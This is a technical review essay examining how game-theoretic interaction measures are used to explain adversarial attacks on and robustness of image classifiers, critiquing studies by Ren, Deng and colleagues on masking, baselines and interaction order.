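The attack on the three-way term changes only order 1, where each pair loses 6. The attack on the two-way term lowers both orders of the pair (1, 2) by 6, because variables 1 and 2 have their joint effect whether or not variable 3 is visible. Zhang and colleagues note that an interaction of order m includes the effects of smaller sets as well as those that need all m context variables. They also define a purified version that subtracts the smaller effects. In the original example, it gives every pair a value of 3 at order 1, which is the three-way term. The same kind of subtraction gives the Harsanyi interaction of an exact set of variables. But Ren and colleagues use the unpurified version in their study of attacks.

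High-order interactions are hard to interpret because they also include effects that need only a few variables. If an effect needs five particular variables out of 256, the interaction between two of them includes it only when the other three are in the context. That happens in about 0.1% of contexts of size 25 and 88% of contexts of size 243. An attack on a five-cell pattern would therefore change high-order interactions much more than low-order ones, even though the pattern covers only 2% of the image.

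### A score with no interactions

An attack can also succeed without changing any interaction. Suppose the output is a weighted sum w·x, and masking replaces each xᵢ with a baseline value bᵢ. Making variable i visible then changes the output by

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = w_i\,(x_i - b_i)$$

This amount is the same whatever else is visible, so Δv is zero for every pair in every context, and the interactions are zero at every order. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) derive the same formula for a linear model with independent variables, using each variable's average as the baseline.

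The attacker can still lower the score by ε‖w‖₁, as in the linear game. All interactions remain zero, so the attack changes only the single-variable terms.

Ren and colleagues leave out the terms for single variables, such as pixels, when they break down the effect of an attack, because they argue that a single variable usually matters little. But many small terms can add up to a large effect, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples. If Goodfellow and colleagues are right that deep networks are vulnerable partly because they behave almost linearly, an analysis of interactions alone will not account for that part of the vulnerability.

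In the linear game of Balcan and colleagues, all classifiers have additive scores, so the interactions are zero both for the classifier with no robust accuracy and for the one with 70%. Adversarial training changes which features the learner uses, but this change appears only in the single-variable terms.

Researchers could check the size of the omitted part with little computation. With 256 variables, this takes 257 runs of the network per image, one with every variable masked and 256 with a single different variable visible each time.

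### From pixels to grid cells

A standard ImageNet photograph has 224 × 224 pixels, or about 50,000, which is far too many for an exact calculation. Ren and colleagues divide each image into a 16 × 16 grid and treat each of the 256 cells as one variable. Masking a cell hides all of its 14 × 14 pixels.

The grid also changes what counts as an interaction. If the pixels in a cell together form an edge or a bit of texture, their joint effect counts as the effect of a single cell, so it belongs to the single-variable terms that Ren and colleagues leave out. A finer grid would turn some of that effect into interactions between cells, so results for different grid sizes are not directly comparable.

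Even with 256 cells, a pair has about 10⁷⁵ possible contexts at the middle order. Ren and colleagues therefore draw 200 random pairs per image and 100 random contexts for each pair and order. Computing each Δv takes four network runs, so one order of one image takes 80,000.

*Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) uses the same numbers of pairs and contexts but chooses only pairs within two patches of each other, because neighbouring patches usually interact more strongly. Its averages therefore describe neighbours rather than all pairs. It measures 13 orders on each of 50 images, which takes more than 40 million runs per network.

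They also tested how much estimates of interaction strength vary between repeated samples. Interaction strength is the average absolute interaction at one order divided by the average across orders. With 100 contexts per pair, two estimates differed by less than 5% of the average interaction strength. When they redrew the 200 pairs as well, the difference was less than 10%. They ran these tests on an AlexNet trained on Tiny-ImageNet and a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10.

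Taking absolute values of estimated interactions introduces an error that repeated sampling cannot reveal, because the error is the same every time. If a pair's true interaction is zero but Δv varies between contexts with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 contexts will typically differ from zero by about 0.08. Once the sign is removed, these differences look like real interaction strength. Ren and colleagues compare original and attacked images using signed averages, which avoid this problem but can let positive and negative interactions cancel out.

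### Log-probability or logit

The size of an interaction also depends on which output v stands for. Ren and colleagues use the log probability of a class, while Deng and colleagues use the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) also gives the log-odds as its example of an output for image classification.

A two-class classifier might have log-odds of 0 when both of its input variables are masked. Unmasking either variable would add 2 to the log-odds, whether or not the other is masked.

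| | Both masked | One visible | Both visible | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Log-probability | −0.693 | −0.127 | −0.018 | −0.46 |

The log-probability has a negative interaction only because it levels off as the probability approaches 1. Two networks that combine the evidence in the same way but differ in confidence can therefore have different interactions. An attack that lowers confidence can also change the interactions without changing how the network combines the evidence.

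With more than two classes, the log-odds of one class against all the others can also be non-additive even if the network is linear. The logits, which are the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities, remain additive in that case. However, raising every logit by the same amount changes v but not the network's answer. Measuring interactions with both log-odds and logits would show whether a result depends on which is used.

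### What masking adds to an image

Masking a cell replaces its pixels with other pixels, and the network may respond to those. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of ImageNet photographs and tested a ResNet-50 on them. When parts of a flatworm were hidden, the network's predictions included "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". When a random half of each image was hidden, predictions across the dataset shifted toward a few such classes. Once a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had little to do with the original picture. Other ways of filling the hidden patches gave similar results.

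Masking alters the image most at low orders. At order 0.1n, almost 90% of the image is masked, and only orders above about 0.75n leave three-quarters of it visible. Low-order interactions are therefore measured on images very unlike the network's training data. Masking also removes most of the attacker's changes at low orders, because at most m + 2 cells of the attacked image are visible at order m. Low-order interactions could change less under attack for that reason alone.

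An error that is the same in all four masked images cancels out in Δv. But several masked cells can create a crossword pattern that none of them would create alone, and the pattern's effect appears in Δv as an interaction. Comparing an original image with its attacked copy helps, because the same masks create the same patterns in both. Using the same masks helps less when researchers compare two networks, which may respond differently to masked cells.

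Jain and colleagues offer two remedies. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of separate patches, so researchers can delete a patch instead of painting over it. The prediction of the transformer they tested often stayed the same with large parts of the image missing, and when it changed, it usually changed to a related class. For convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, training with half the patches hidden made predictions much more stable. But this training produces a new network, whose interactions may differ from those of the network researchers wanted to explain.

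*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes correcting the bias without changing the network, by applying a linear adjustment to the logits of masked images. This was enough to reduce the bias in the paper's experiments, so the paper calls the bias superficial, but it notes that the bias may be harder to correct in some kinds of network.

### Choosing a baseline

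The baseline value also affects the size of an interaction. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, give the example f = w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3), with inputs x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4. If the baselines are 2 and 3, masking either variable makes the product zero, so the only effect is an interaction of w. If both baselines are 1, the interaction is 6w, and the variables also appear to have separate effects of −4w and −3w.

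To test common baselines, Ren, Zhou and colleagues masked random cells in 20 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They added up the absolute joint effects that remained or appeared after masking, subtracted the level found in white noise, and divided the result by the total for the original image. A lower ratio indicates a better baseline.

| Baseline | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
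| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values drawn to fit the visible part | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The average value, the usual choice in studies of interactions, did fairly well on digits but worst on colour photographs. Ren, Zhou and colleagues suggest that it scatters grey dots over the image, and that these dots can form new edges.

Their own method learns a baseline that makes the effects of small sets of variables as weak as possible. On artificial functions with known correct baselines, it found the right value about 98% of the time. The results in the table are less convincing, because the test counts much the same effects that the method is designed to reduce. This design would also make the method an awkward choice for studying whether adversarial training strengthens low-order interactions.

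Ren and colleagues checked the baseline in their ImageNet study by repeating the measurements on a ResNet-18 with masked cells set to zeros instead of averages. Their main conclusion did not change, so it is less likely to depend on one particular baseline. But both baselines fill masked cells with a constant colour, so the check does not rule out an error that they share.

Filling masked cells with values that fit the visible ones would make the images more natural, but Kumar and colleagues show that it creates other problems. The method needs a model of how every subset of variables depends on the rest, and a variable can receive credit even if the network ignores it. Suppose a network outputs x₁, which averages 0, and x₂ is always a copy of x₁. Seeing either variable reveals the output, so v is x₁ when at least one is visible and 0 otherwise. The interaction is then x₁ − x₁ − x₁ + 0 =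 −x₁, although the network never uses x₂. Neighbouring parts of a photograph are often similar, so interactions measured this way would partly describe the photographs rather than the network.

With fixed baselines, v may depend on how the network treats unnatural inputs. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Slack and colleagues (2020), who built models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs used by a popular explanation method, so the method made the models look fair.

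### Objections to Shapley-based measures

Some objections would apply even if masking worked perfectly. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies d independent variables, each with an average of 0. The Shapley value gives every variable an equal share of the output, even if one is much larger than the others. Splitting interactions by order shows that the variables work only as a complete set, but still not that one is larger. The output is zero unless every variable is visible, so each pair's interaction equals the full output at the highest order and zero at all others.

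*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for some yes-or-no functions, an irrelevant feature has a higher Shapley value than a relevant one. A feature is irrelevant in this sense if it appears in no rule that explains the prediction without unnecessary conditions. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that such misrankings arise partly because the Shapley value counts every set of features, including sets that should not count in an explanation.

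Studies that compare average interactions before and after an attack do not rank features, so the proof about rankings does not directly undermine them. The objection to counting every set is more relevant, since an interaction of order m also averages over all contexts of its size, however unnatural. The decomposition does not resolve this objection. Its terms add up correctly for any function v, even one that assigns random numbers to the sets, so their adding up is no evidence that they describe how the network works.

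Another difficulty is that masking changes an image much more than an attacker does. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. At x = 1 the output is 2, compared with an average output of 0, so x has a Shapley value of 2. Yet any change from x = 1 lowers the output, even an increase in x. Similarly, a strong interaction in an unaltered image does not show that a small perturbation can change that interaction. Researchers have to run the attack and measure the interactions again on the altered image.

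## The 2021 ImageNet study of interactions under attack

In *Game-theoretic Understanding of Adversarially Learned Features* (2021), Ren, Zhang and colleagues measured interactions in ImageNet photographs before and after an attack. They later published the study at NeurIPS as *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*. They concluded that attacks fool a network mainly by changing its high-order interactions, and that adversarial training protects a network by giving it low-order interactions specific to each class. Their measurements differed clearly between normally and adversarially trained networks but did not establish the cause of the difference.

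### Networks and attacks

Ren and colleagues tested six convolutional networks: ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50, a wider ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16. They compared a normally trained version of each with an adversarially trained one. They also tested PointNet++, which classifies three-dimensional objects from sets of points.

The ImageNet networks came from a collection released with *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). The collection's ResNet-18 classifies about 70% of clean images correctly after ordinary training, and between 42% and 66% after adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks, depending on the perturbation budget used in training. The two versions therefore differ in accuracy as well as robustness, and probably also in confidence, which affects any interaction measured on the log probability.

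Ren and colleagues used PGD attacks with a budget of 32/255, about an eighth of the pixel range, and steps of 2/255. The same number of steps would hurt a normally trained network much more than a robust one, so they matched the attacks by effect. Untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, lowered the correct class's logit by about 8. Targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen class, raised that class's logit by about 8 relative to the correct one.

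### Which orders change

In the standard ResNet-18, the average interaction at order 0.95n fell from 0.01 to −0.059, while interactions below order 0.5n fell only a little. High-order interactions also fell in the adversarially trained networks, but lower orders accounted for more of the change there. The table gives each order's share of the total change in ResNet-18, for seven of the eleven orders that Ren and colleagues measured.

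| Order | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1n | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.3n | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| 0.5n | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.7n | 6.6% | 10.0% |
| 0.8n | 10.3% | 10.8% |
| 0.9n | 21.9% | 14.4% |
| 0.95n | 38.3% | 16.0% |

These shares exaggerate how much the highest orders matter to the output, because an order's weight in the decomposition falls from about 76 at 0.7n to 12 at 0.95n. Once weighted, an order at 0.7n contributes about as much to the attack's effect on the standard network as one at 0.95n. In the adversarially trained network, the contributions peak between 0.4n and 0.5n.

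Ren and colleagues call an order's weighted change its attacking utility. If all the changes have the same sign, interpolating between the measured orders suggests that orders below 0.5n account for roughly a quarter of the effect in the standard ResNet-18 and half in the adversarially trained one, so the difference between the networks is large even after weighting. The claim that attacks on standard networks work mainly through high orders also holds, but the effect is spread over a wide range of orders, not just the very highest.

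The absolute sizes are harder to accept. The fall of 0.069 at order 0.95n, combined with the shares in the table, implies that each order between 0.7n and 0.95n lowers the log probability by about 0.9. Together, these roughly 64 orders should lower it by nearly 60, but the attack lowered the correct class's logit by only about 8. The log probability can fall further than the logit because the attack also raises the logits of wrong classes, but a gap of 50 is implausible.

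One possible reason is that the sampled pairs interact more strongly than most pairs. Another is that other terms cancel most of the effect, perhaps including the single-cell terms that Ren and colleagues treat as negligible. Comparisons between orders are probably more reliable than the absolute values.

Further checks gave the same pattern. Interactions measured on the output for the target class rose at high orders, as expected if the attack builds up evidence for that class. Running PGD on the standard ResNet-18 for 32 iterations instead of 4 increased the change from 0.23 to 0.61 at order 0.95n and from 0.05 to 0.15 at order 0.7n. Both grew by a factor of nearly three, so the stronger attack produced a larger change with much the same profile.

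Ren and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained for randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise. Again, attacks mainly changed high-order interactions, and low-order interactions accounted for more of the effect on the output. This shift can therefore occur without adversarial training.

### Small contexts hide most of the attack

The average interaction has a simpler meaning than its definition suggests. Let V(k) be the network's average output when k randomly chosen cells are visible. Averaged over all pairs, the interaction of order m is

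$$\bar I^{(m)} = V(m+2) - 2V(m+1) + V(m)$$

This follows from an identity that Ren and colleagues prove in their supplement. A cell's average interaction of order m with the other cells equals the increase in its average contribution when the context grows from m cells to m + 1. Averaging over all cells gives the formula.

The formula measures how sharply the curve of V bends. If each extra visible cell adds the same amount to the output on average, the curve is a straight line and the average interaction is zero at every order. The average therefore depends on how many cells are visible but not on which cells work together, and positive and negative interactions between pairs can cancel.

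The same formula applies to the damage done by an attack, which is the output for the original image minus the output for the attacked image with the same cells visible. If the damage grows in proportion to the number of visible cells, the attack does not change the average interaction at any order. If it grows with the square of that number, the attack changes all orders equally. If it grows faster, for example with the cube, the attack changes high orders more than low ones.

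Masking hides most of the attack from low-order interactions, but this alone cannot explain why they look stable. If the damage grew linearly as more of the attacked image appeared, interactions of every order would stay unchanged. The measurements show that the damage accelerates instead.

However, the attack itself is a likely cause of this acceleration. PGD computes its perturbation on the complete image, adjusting all the cells to work together. Masking some of them disrupts their combined effect, whatever features the network uses. The results therefore do not show that low-order interactions are what Ren and colleagues call "naturally robust". A fairer test would run PGD on the masked images, so that the perturbation could adapt to each set of visible cells.

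Perturbation size may also explain some of the difference between the two kinds of network. Ren and colleagues matched attacks by their effect, and a robust network usually needs a larger perturbation to produce the same effect. Each cell then carries more of the perturbation, so even a small context may contain enough to do damage. In a separate experiment with the same budget and number of steps for both networks, perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 18.7 for the adversarially trained ResNet-18 and 9.7 for the standard one. Comparing attacks of equal length as well as equal effect would show how much this matters.

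*Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) addresses a related concern, that interactions among many variables simply receive more noise. The paper agrees that they do, but argues that their signal also grows with the number of variables. With random Gaussian noise, the median ratio of noise to signal was about the same for interactions among few variables and among many. This only partly answers the concern, because an attacker, unlike random noise, coordinates the changes across the image. The paper also measures the effects of exact sets of variables, whereas Ren and colleagues average over contexts of a given size.

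*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) also assigns effects to exact sets of variables and uses real attacks. In a VGG-16 trained on handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations changed the effects of large sets more than those of small ones. Assigning effects to exact sets avoids the problem that high orders include the effects of small sets, but a larger set still contains more altered variables.

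### Consistent effects across contexts

To explain why high-order interactions are more stable in adversarially trained networks, Ren and colleagues introduce a measure that they call disentanglement:

$$D^{(m)} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\left[\frac{\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\,\Delta v(i,j,S)\,\right|}{\mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\,\left|\Delta v(i,j,S)\right|}\right]$$

For each pair of cells, the numerator is the absolute value of the average interaction over contexts of size m, and the denominator is the average of the absolute values over the same contexts. If a pair's interaction is 2 in every context, the ratio is 1. If it is 3 in half the contexts and −1 in the other half, the average is 1, the average absolute value is 2, and the ratio is ½. If it is 2 in half the contexts and −2 in the other half, the ratio is 0.

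The adversarially trained networks had higher disentanglement than the standard ones, especially at low orders. Ren and colleagues take this to mean that low-order interactions in the adversarially trained networks carry more information about a specific category. They also assume that networks build high-order interactions out of low-order ones. In their example, simple features of a photograph represent a peacock's body and the green garden behind it. To make the network classify the photograph as a bicycle, an attacker would have to assemble complex bicycle features from these simple ones. That is difficult, so the attacker has to change the low-order interactions instead.

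But the measure tracks how consistent an interaction is, not how well it separates classes. Water and a bird's body may jointly raise the score for a species of duck in every context, which gives a ratio of 1. If they raise the score for another water bird just as consistently, as they may, the interaction does not help tell the two birds apart. The formula cannot detect this because it uses the output for only one class. An interaction that lowers the correct class's score in every context also has a ratio of 1.

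The ratio also does not measure strength, because multiplying all of a pair's interactions by ten leaves it unchanged. Higher disentanglement is therefore not evidence that an adversarially trained network has more or stronger low-order interactions.

A more ordinary explanation is that robust networks react less erratically to masking. At low orders most of the image is masked, and Jain and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 then often responds to the masks themselves. If the response changes with the arrangement of masked cells, the interactions will change sign between contexts and the ratio will fall.

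Some evidence suggests that adversarial training reduces sensitivity to such fine patterns. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared the filters of normally and adversarially trained networks. With adversarial training, the filters' average total variation, which is low when neighbouring weights are similar, fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet, but rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18 to 20. The smoother first-layer filters in the adversarially trained AlexNet also blocked random pixel noise that the standard filters let through.

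The peacock example also fits untargeted attacks poorly, because the attacker does not need to turn a peacock into a bicycle. A similar bird would be enough, and many of the same simple features could support that classification. The argument is more plausible for targeted attacks toward very different classes. Ren and colleagues do not test whether high-order interactions are built from low-order ones, or whether raising disentanglement makes a network more robust. Deng and colleagues later trained networks to favour interactions of particular orders, which is a more direct test of the link between interactions and robustness.

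### What the mutual-information theorem covers

Ren and colleagues also relate interactions to information theory. Their Proposition 1 replaces the log probability with the uncertainty that remains about the network's prediction Y once the variables in S are visible. Information theory measures this by the conditional entropy H(Y|X_S). If v(S) is this entropy, then

$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\left[MI(X_i;X_j;Y \mid X_S)\right]$$

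The quantity in brackets is the information about Y that variables i and j share, given the context:

$$MI(X_i;X_j;Y \mid X_S) = MI(X_i;Y \mid X_S) - MI(X_i;Y \mid X_S, X_j)$$

It is positive when the two variables carry the same information, because once j is known, i has less to add. It is negative when they are informative only together. Suppose that i and j are two fair coin tosses and Y records whether they match. One toss alone gives no information about Y, but it gives one bit if the other is known, so the shared information is 0 − 1 = −1 bit. (The printed proof reverses the sign of v and later that of the shared information, and the two slips cancel.)

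The theorem is correct, but its game differs from the one in the main experiments. The theorem uses entropy, which is averaged over many images, whereas the experiments use the log probability of the correct class in one image at a time. A positive interaction in the log-probability game means that two cells together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, while in the entropy game it means that their information overlaps.

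Ren and colleagues argue that the two payoffs roughly mirror each other, since a high log probability usually goes with low uncertainty. But they limit this claim to correct predictions, and a successful attack makes the prediction wrong. When the network is confident in a wrong answer, the log probability of the correct class and the entropy are both low. The theorem alone therefore does not justify treating the drop in high-order interactions as a loss of shared information.

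As an empirical check, the study repeated the measurements with entropy as the payoff and again found that high-order interactions were more robust in the adversarially trained networks. This result supports the comparison between the networks without relying on the argument that the payoffs mirror each other.

### Local features or global shape

Several earlier studies had found that adversarial training makes networks rely more on object shape and less on texture. A common test comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), which used images with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. A network that answers "cat" has relied on shape.

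Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested networks on altered images from Caltech-256, a set of photographs with 256 object classes and a background class. Stylised images keep the shapes but take their texture from a painting. Extreme saturation pushes every pixel value toward 0 or 1, which removes much of the texture but keeps the contours. Shuffling cuts an image into a grid of large pieces and rearranges them, which breaks up the shapes but keeps most of the texture.

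The study included an underfit network, trained normally but with clean accuracy close to the robust network's, to check that any difference was not just a result of lower clean accuracy. The table gives each network's clean accuracy and its accuracy on altered versions of images it had classified correctly.

| Network | Clean | Stylised | Saturated | Shuffled, 2 × 2 | Shuffled, 4 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
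| Standard | 83.3% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 84.8% | 51.5% |
| Underfit | 69.0% | 9.8% | 23.1% | 75.6% | 33.4% |
| Adversarially trained, ε = 8/255 | 66.4% | 19.8% | 51.9% | 58.1% | 20.1% |

The adversarially trained network performed much better than the standard network on saturated images and worse on shuffled ones. Its advantage on stylised images was small here but larger on Tiny ImageNet, where its accuracy was 18.8%, compared with 7.3%. Zhang and Zhu concluded that adversarial training helps networks capture long-range patterns such as shapes.

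Ren and colleagues propose revising this conclusion. They attribute these networks' robustness to low-order interactions, which they equate with local features, rather than to models of an object's whole shape. Their view depends on a small context being a local one. But a context of order 0.1n consists of about 26 cells drawn at random from the whole image, and the two cells whose interaction is measured may lie in opposite corners. An interaction between the two ends of a long outline can therefore be of low order, while an effect that needs five adjacent cells appears mainly at high orders.

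To support the link between order and locality, Ren and colleagues took the pairs with the strongest interactions and visualized the contexts that strengthened them. Low-order contexts seemed to show simple local features, and high-order ones more complex global features. But the examples come from normally trained networks, so they do not show what an adversarially trained network has learned. In the ResNet-50 examples, the smallest context is 0.3n, or almost a third of the image.

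The shuffling results are also difficult to explain if robust networks use only local features. On a 16 × 16 grid of cells, cutting an image into four quarters separates only 7% of neighbouring pairs. Yet the adversarially trained network misclassified about 42% of the images it had classified correctly before shuffling, compared with 15% for the standard network and 24% for the underfit one. Some of this drop in accuracy may have a local cause, because shuffling also creates false edges along the cuts, which might cause errors in a network that relies on contours.

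Chen and colleagues found a similar preference for shape in ImageNet networks trained against ℓ2 attacks. On images with conflicting shape and texture, three adversarially trained architectures gave the shape's label in 67% of the cases where they gave either one's label, compared with 25% for the standard versions. The robust ResNet-50 classified 22% of plain silhouettes correctly, compared with 4% for the standard one. On shuffled images, its accuracy was 34%, compared with the standard network's 58%.

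Their results for individual hidden units suggest a different conclusion. They used Network Dissection, which matches units to visual concepts such as objects, textures and colours. After adversarial training, more units detected textures and colours, fewer detected whole objects, and each unit responded to fewer kinds of input. Units that detected textures could still be important for recognising shapes.

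These findings are compatible if a network uses simple units to recognise shapes. Each unit may detect only a simple pattern, while the network's answer depends on the arrangement of many small pieces of contour across the image. Ren and colleagues may be right that adversarially trained networks contain simpler features, but their measurements do not show that these networks ignore global shape. Measuring interactions separately for nearby and distant pairs would be a better test of that than varying the number of visible cells.

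### Detecting and reversing attacks

Ren and colleagues use their results to explain why some other methods work. One is ML-LOO, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2019 for detecting adversarial examples. It masks one variable at a time and records how much the score of the predicted class changes. This change is the variable's contribution in the largest possible context, with all n − 1 other variables visible. It equals

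$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) = v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset) + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\,\sum_{m=0}^{n-2} I^{(m)}(i,j)$$

A contribution measured in a smaller context leaves out the highest orders, which attacks change most. The identity is exact and makes the explanation plausible. But ML-LOO measures contributions to the predicted class, which is wrong once the attack has succeeded, so the relevant evidence is the rise in high-order interactions for the target class. Ren and colleagues also apply their account to defences based on an image's rank, the number of independent components needed to rebuild it exactly.

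Recoverability is the extent to which a second attack can undo the first. Ren and colleagues attacked images with perturbations of up to 16/255, then attacked them again with the correct label as the target. The table gives the average ℓ2 distance from the original image.

| Training | Network | After attack | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ResNet-18 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Standard | ResNet-50 | 9.6 | 13.4 |
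| Standard | DenseNet-161 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| Adversarial | ResNet-18 | 18.7 | 11.5 |
| Adversarial | ResNet-50 | 18.3 | 12.7 |
| Adversarial | DenseNet-161 | 18.6 | 13.3 |

The second attack moved images back toward the originals in the adversarially trained networks and farther away in the standard ones. Ren and colleagues suggest that changes to low-order interactions are easier to reverse because they depend on fewer other variables. A smoother loss would have the same effect, because if the gradient changes little between the original and the attacked image, the second attack will roughly retrace the path of the first. The distances are consistent with both explanations.

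### Transformers, fog and noise

Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, independently checked the claim about standard networks. They attacked 50 ImageNet photographs with an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method and a budget of 16/255. They used log-odds instead of log probability, and sampled only pairs within two patches of each other. They tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and AlexNet, and two vision transformers, Swin-T and DeiT-Ti.

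ResNet-18 showed much the same pattern as before, with strongly negative interactions between orders 0.8n and 1.0n, and AlexNet behaved similarly. The finding therefore does not depend on using the log probability or on sampling pairs from the whole image. In Swin-T, however, the interactions shifted only slightly toward negative values. From middle to high orders, the middle half of the values was spread almost evenly on either side of zero. DeiT-Ti gave nearly the same result.

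Sumiyasu and colleagues suggest that the smaller shift may explain why Swin-T is more robust than ResNet-18. In a test on 1,000 images per network, an attack with a budget of 0.5/255 fooled ResNet-18 on 92% of them and Swin-T on 77%. But attacks with budgets of 4/255 and above fooled both networks on every image. At 16/255, the budget they used to measure interactions, Swin-T was no more robust than ResNet-18, yet its interactions changed much less. So an attack can succeed without a large drop in high-order interactions.

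Like attacks, fog and noise can change high-order interactions. When fog caused ResNet-18 to misclassify an image, low-order interactions were weaker than in correctly classified clean images and high-order ones were moderately stronger. Gaussian noise had a similar effect on every network except AlexNet. But when ResNet-18 misclassified clean images, its interactions were almost the same as in those it classified correctly.

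When Sumiyasu and colleagues measured only the absolute strength of interactions in clean images, all four networks looked alike, with strong interactions at both low and high orders. The signed values differed between networks. At order 0, for example, the middle half of the interactions in correctly classified images was entirely positive for Swin-T but included both signs for ResNet-18.

The study also examined which adversarial images fool networks other than the one they were made for. Images with above-median high-order interactions transferred better if they were made for ResNet-18 but worse if they were made for Swin-T. The relationship between high-order interactions and transfer can therefore reverse between architectures.

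Sumiyasu and colleagues did not test adversarially trained networks, so their study does not test the claim about low-order interactions. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* offers a little evidence on what such networks share. It measured how often the interactions found in one VGG network also appeared in another, separately trained one. In most comparisons, the overlap was higher for pairs of adversarially trained networks, but never by more than 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

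## Changing interactions to test their effect on robustness

The ImageNet study compared normally trained networks with adversarially trained ones. These differ in much more than their interactions, so the comparison cannot show whether high-order interactions make a network vulnerable or only accompany something else that does. A better test is to change the interactions deliberately and then attack the network. Deng and colleagues (2025) did this by adding training losses that strengthen or weaken interactions of chosen orders.

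### Why interaction order could matter

Suppose an input has 12 variables, each with the value 1, and masking sets a variable to 0. The attacker may change each variable by up to 0.1. All four scores in the table are 1 on the full input and 0 when every variable is masked.

| Score | Interactions | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the variables | None | 0.90 |
| Average of six products of two variables each | Within each product, at every order | 0.81 |
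| Product of all 12 variables | Only at the highest order | 0.28 |
| Smallest of the 12 variables | Only at the highest order | 0.90 |

The product of all 12 values is fragile because the small reductions multiply. A network that combined its inputs this way would be vulnerable because of its high-order interactions. But the attack barely affects a score equal to the smallest of the 12 values. Masking gives exactly the same interactions for this score as for the product, since both are 0 unless all 12 variables are visible.

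Knowing the interaction order is therefore not enough to tell how robust a network is, and Deng and colleagues accepted in the 2021 version of their work that interaction order "does not fully determine" robustness. High-order interactions could still make networks more fragile in practice if training tends to produce functions more like the product than the minimum.

### Strong interactions at low and high orders

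Deng and colleagues found that interaction strength in ordinary networks follows a U shape, usually high below order 0.1n, low around 0.5n and high again above 0.9n. They call the dip the interaction bottleneck. They found it in convolutional networks, vision transformers, language models such as BERT, networks that classify three-dimensional point clouds, and small networks for tabular data. During training, the U shape was there by epoch 10 and changed little afterwards. They conclude that networks easily learn joint effects that depend on very little or nearly all of the rest of the input, but struggle to learn those that depend on a moderate amount of it.

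However, the definition of an interaction tends to produce a U shape even without learning. An interaction of order m is an average over contexts. With 12 variables, a pair has 252 contexts at order 5, but only one at order 0 and one at the highest order. If v assigned an independent random number to every set of visible variables, the average at order 5 would typically be about a sixteenth as large as at either end. Trained networks are less erratic, but part of the dip may still come from strong effects that cancel between contexts. Taking the absolute value of Δv in each context before averaging would distinguish these cancelling effects from effects that are weak in every context.

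### The gradient argument for the bottleneck

Deng and colleagues explain the bottleneck with a similar argument about averages, applied to gradients. Since the network's output is a weighted sum of interactions plus single-variable effects, they can split each training step into parts, one for each pair and order. The part for order m is the interaction's weight in the output multiplied by the average gradient of Δv over all contexts of that size. If the gradients for different contexts point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and they cancel most where there are most contexts. The typical size of the part for order m is then proportional to

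$$F^{(m)} = \frac{n-m-1}{n(n-1)} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{\binom{n-2}{m}}}$$

With 12 variables, F falls to about 3% of its order-0 value at order 5, then rises to about 9% at order 10, the last order.

The proof assumes that the gradients average to zero, are independent between contexts, and have the same variance for every context size. Deng and colleagues tested the zero-average assumption on a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny-ImageNet, using ten images, ten pairs per image and 1,000 contexts. Along the five directions in which the gradients varied most, the averages were small compared with the spread. But the spread changed with context size. After 40 epochs, the standard deviation along the first direction was 0.40 for contexts of size 0.05n and 1.55 for those of size 0.95n. Deng and colleagues consider this change negligible because the number of contexts changes far more across sizes.

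The independence assumption is harder to accept, because two contexts that share most of their cells produce nearly the same masked image, so their gradients should be similar and not cancel. With the 256 cells of an ImageNet grid, the formula makes the middle order about 10³⁸ times weaker than order 0. Even a slight similarity between the gradients, or an average slightly different from zero, would outweigh a term that small. To match their measurements, Deng and colleagues replaced n in the formula with a much smaller number, arguing that networks represent their inputs redundantly. Because they could choose this number, the match supports the general idea that gradients cancel but not the formula itself.

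The robustness experiments require only a way to change the strength of interactions at different orders, so they do not depend on this explanation.

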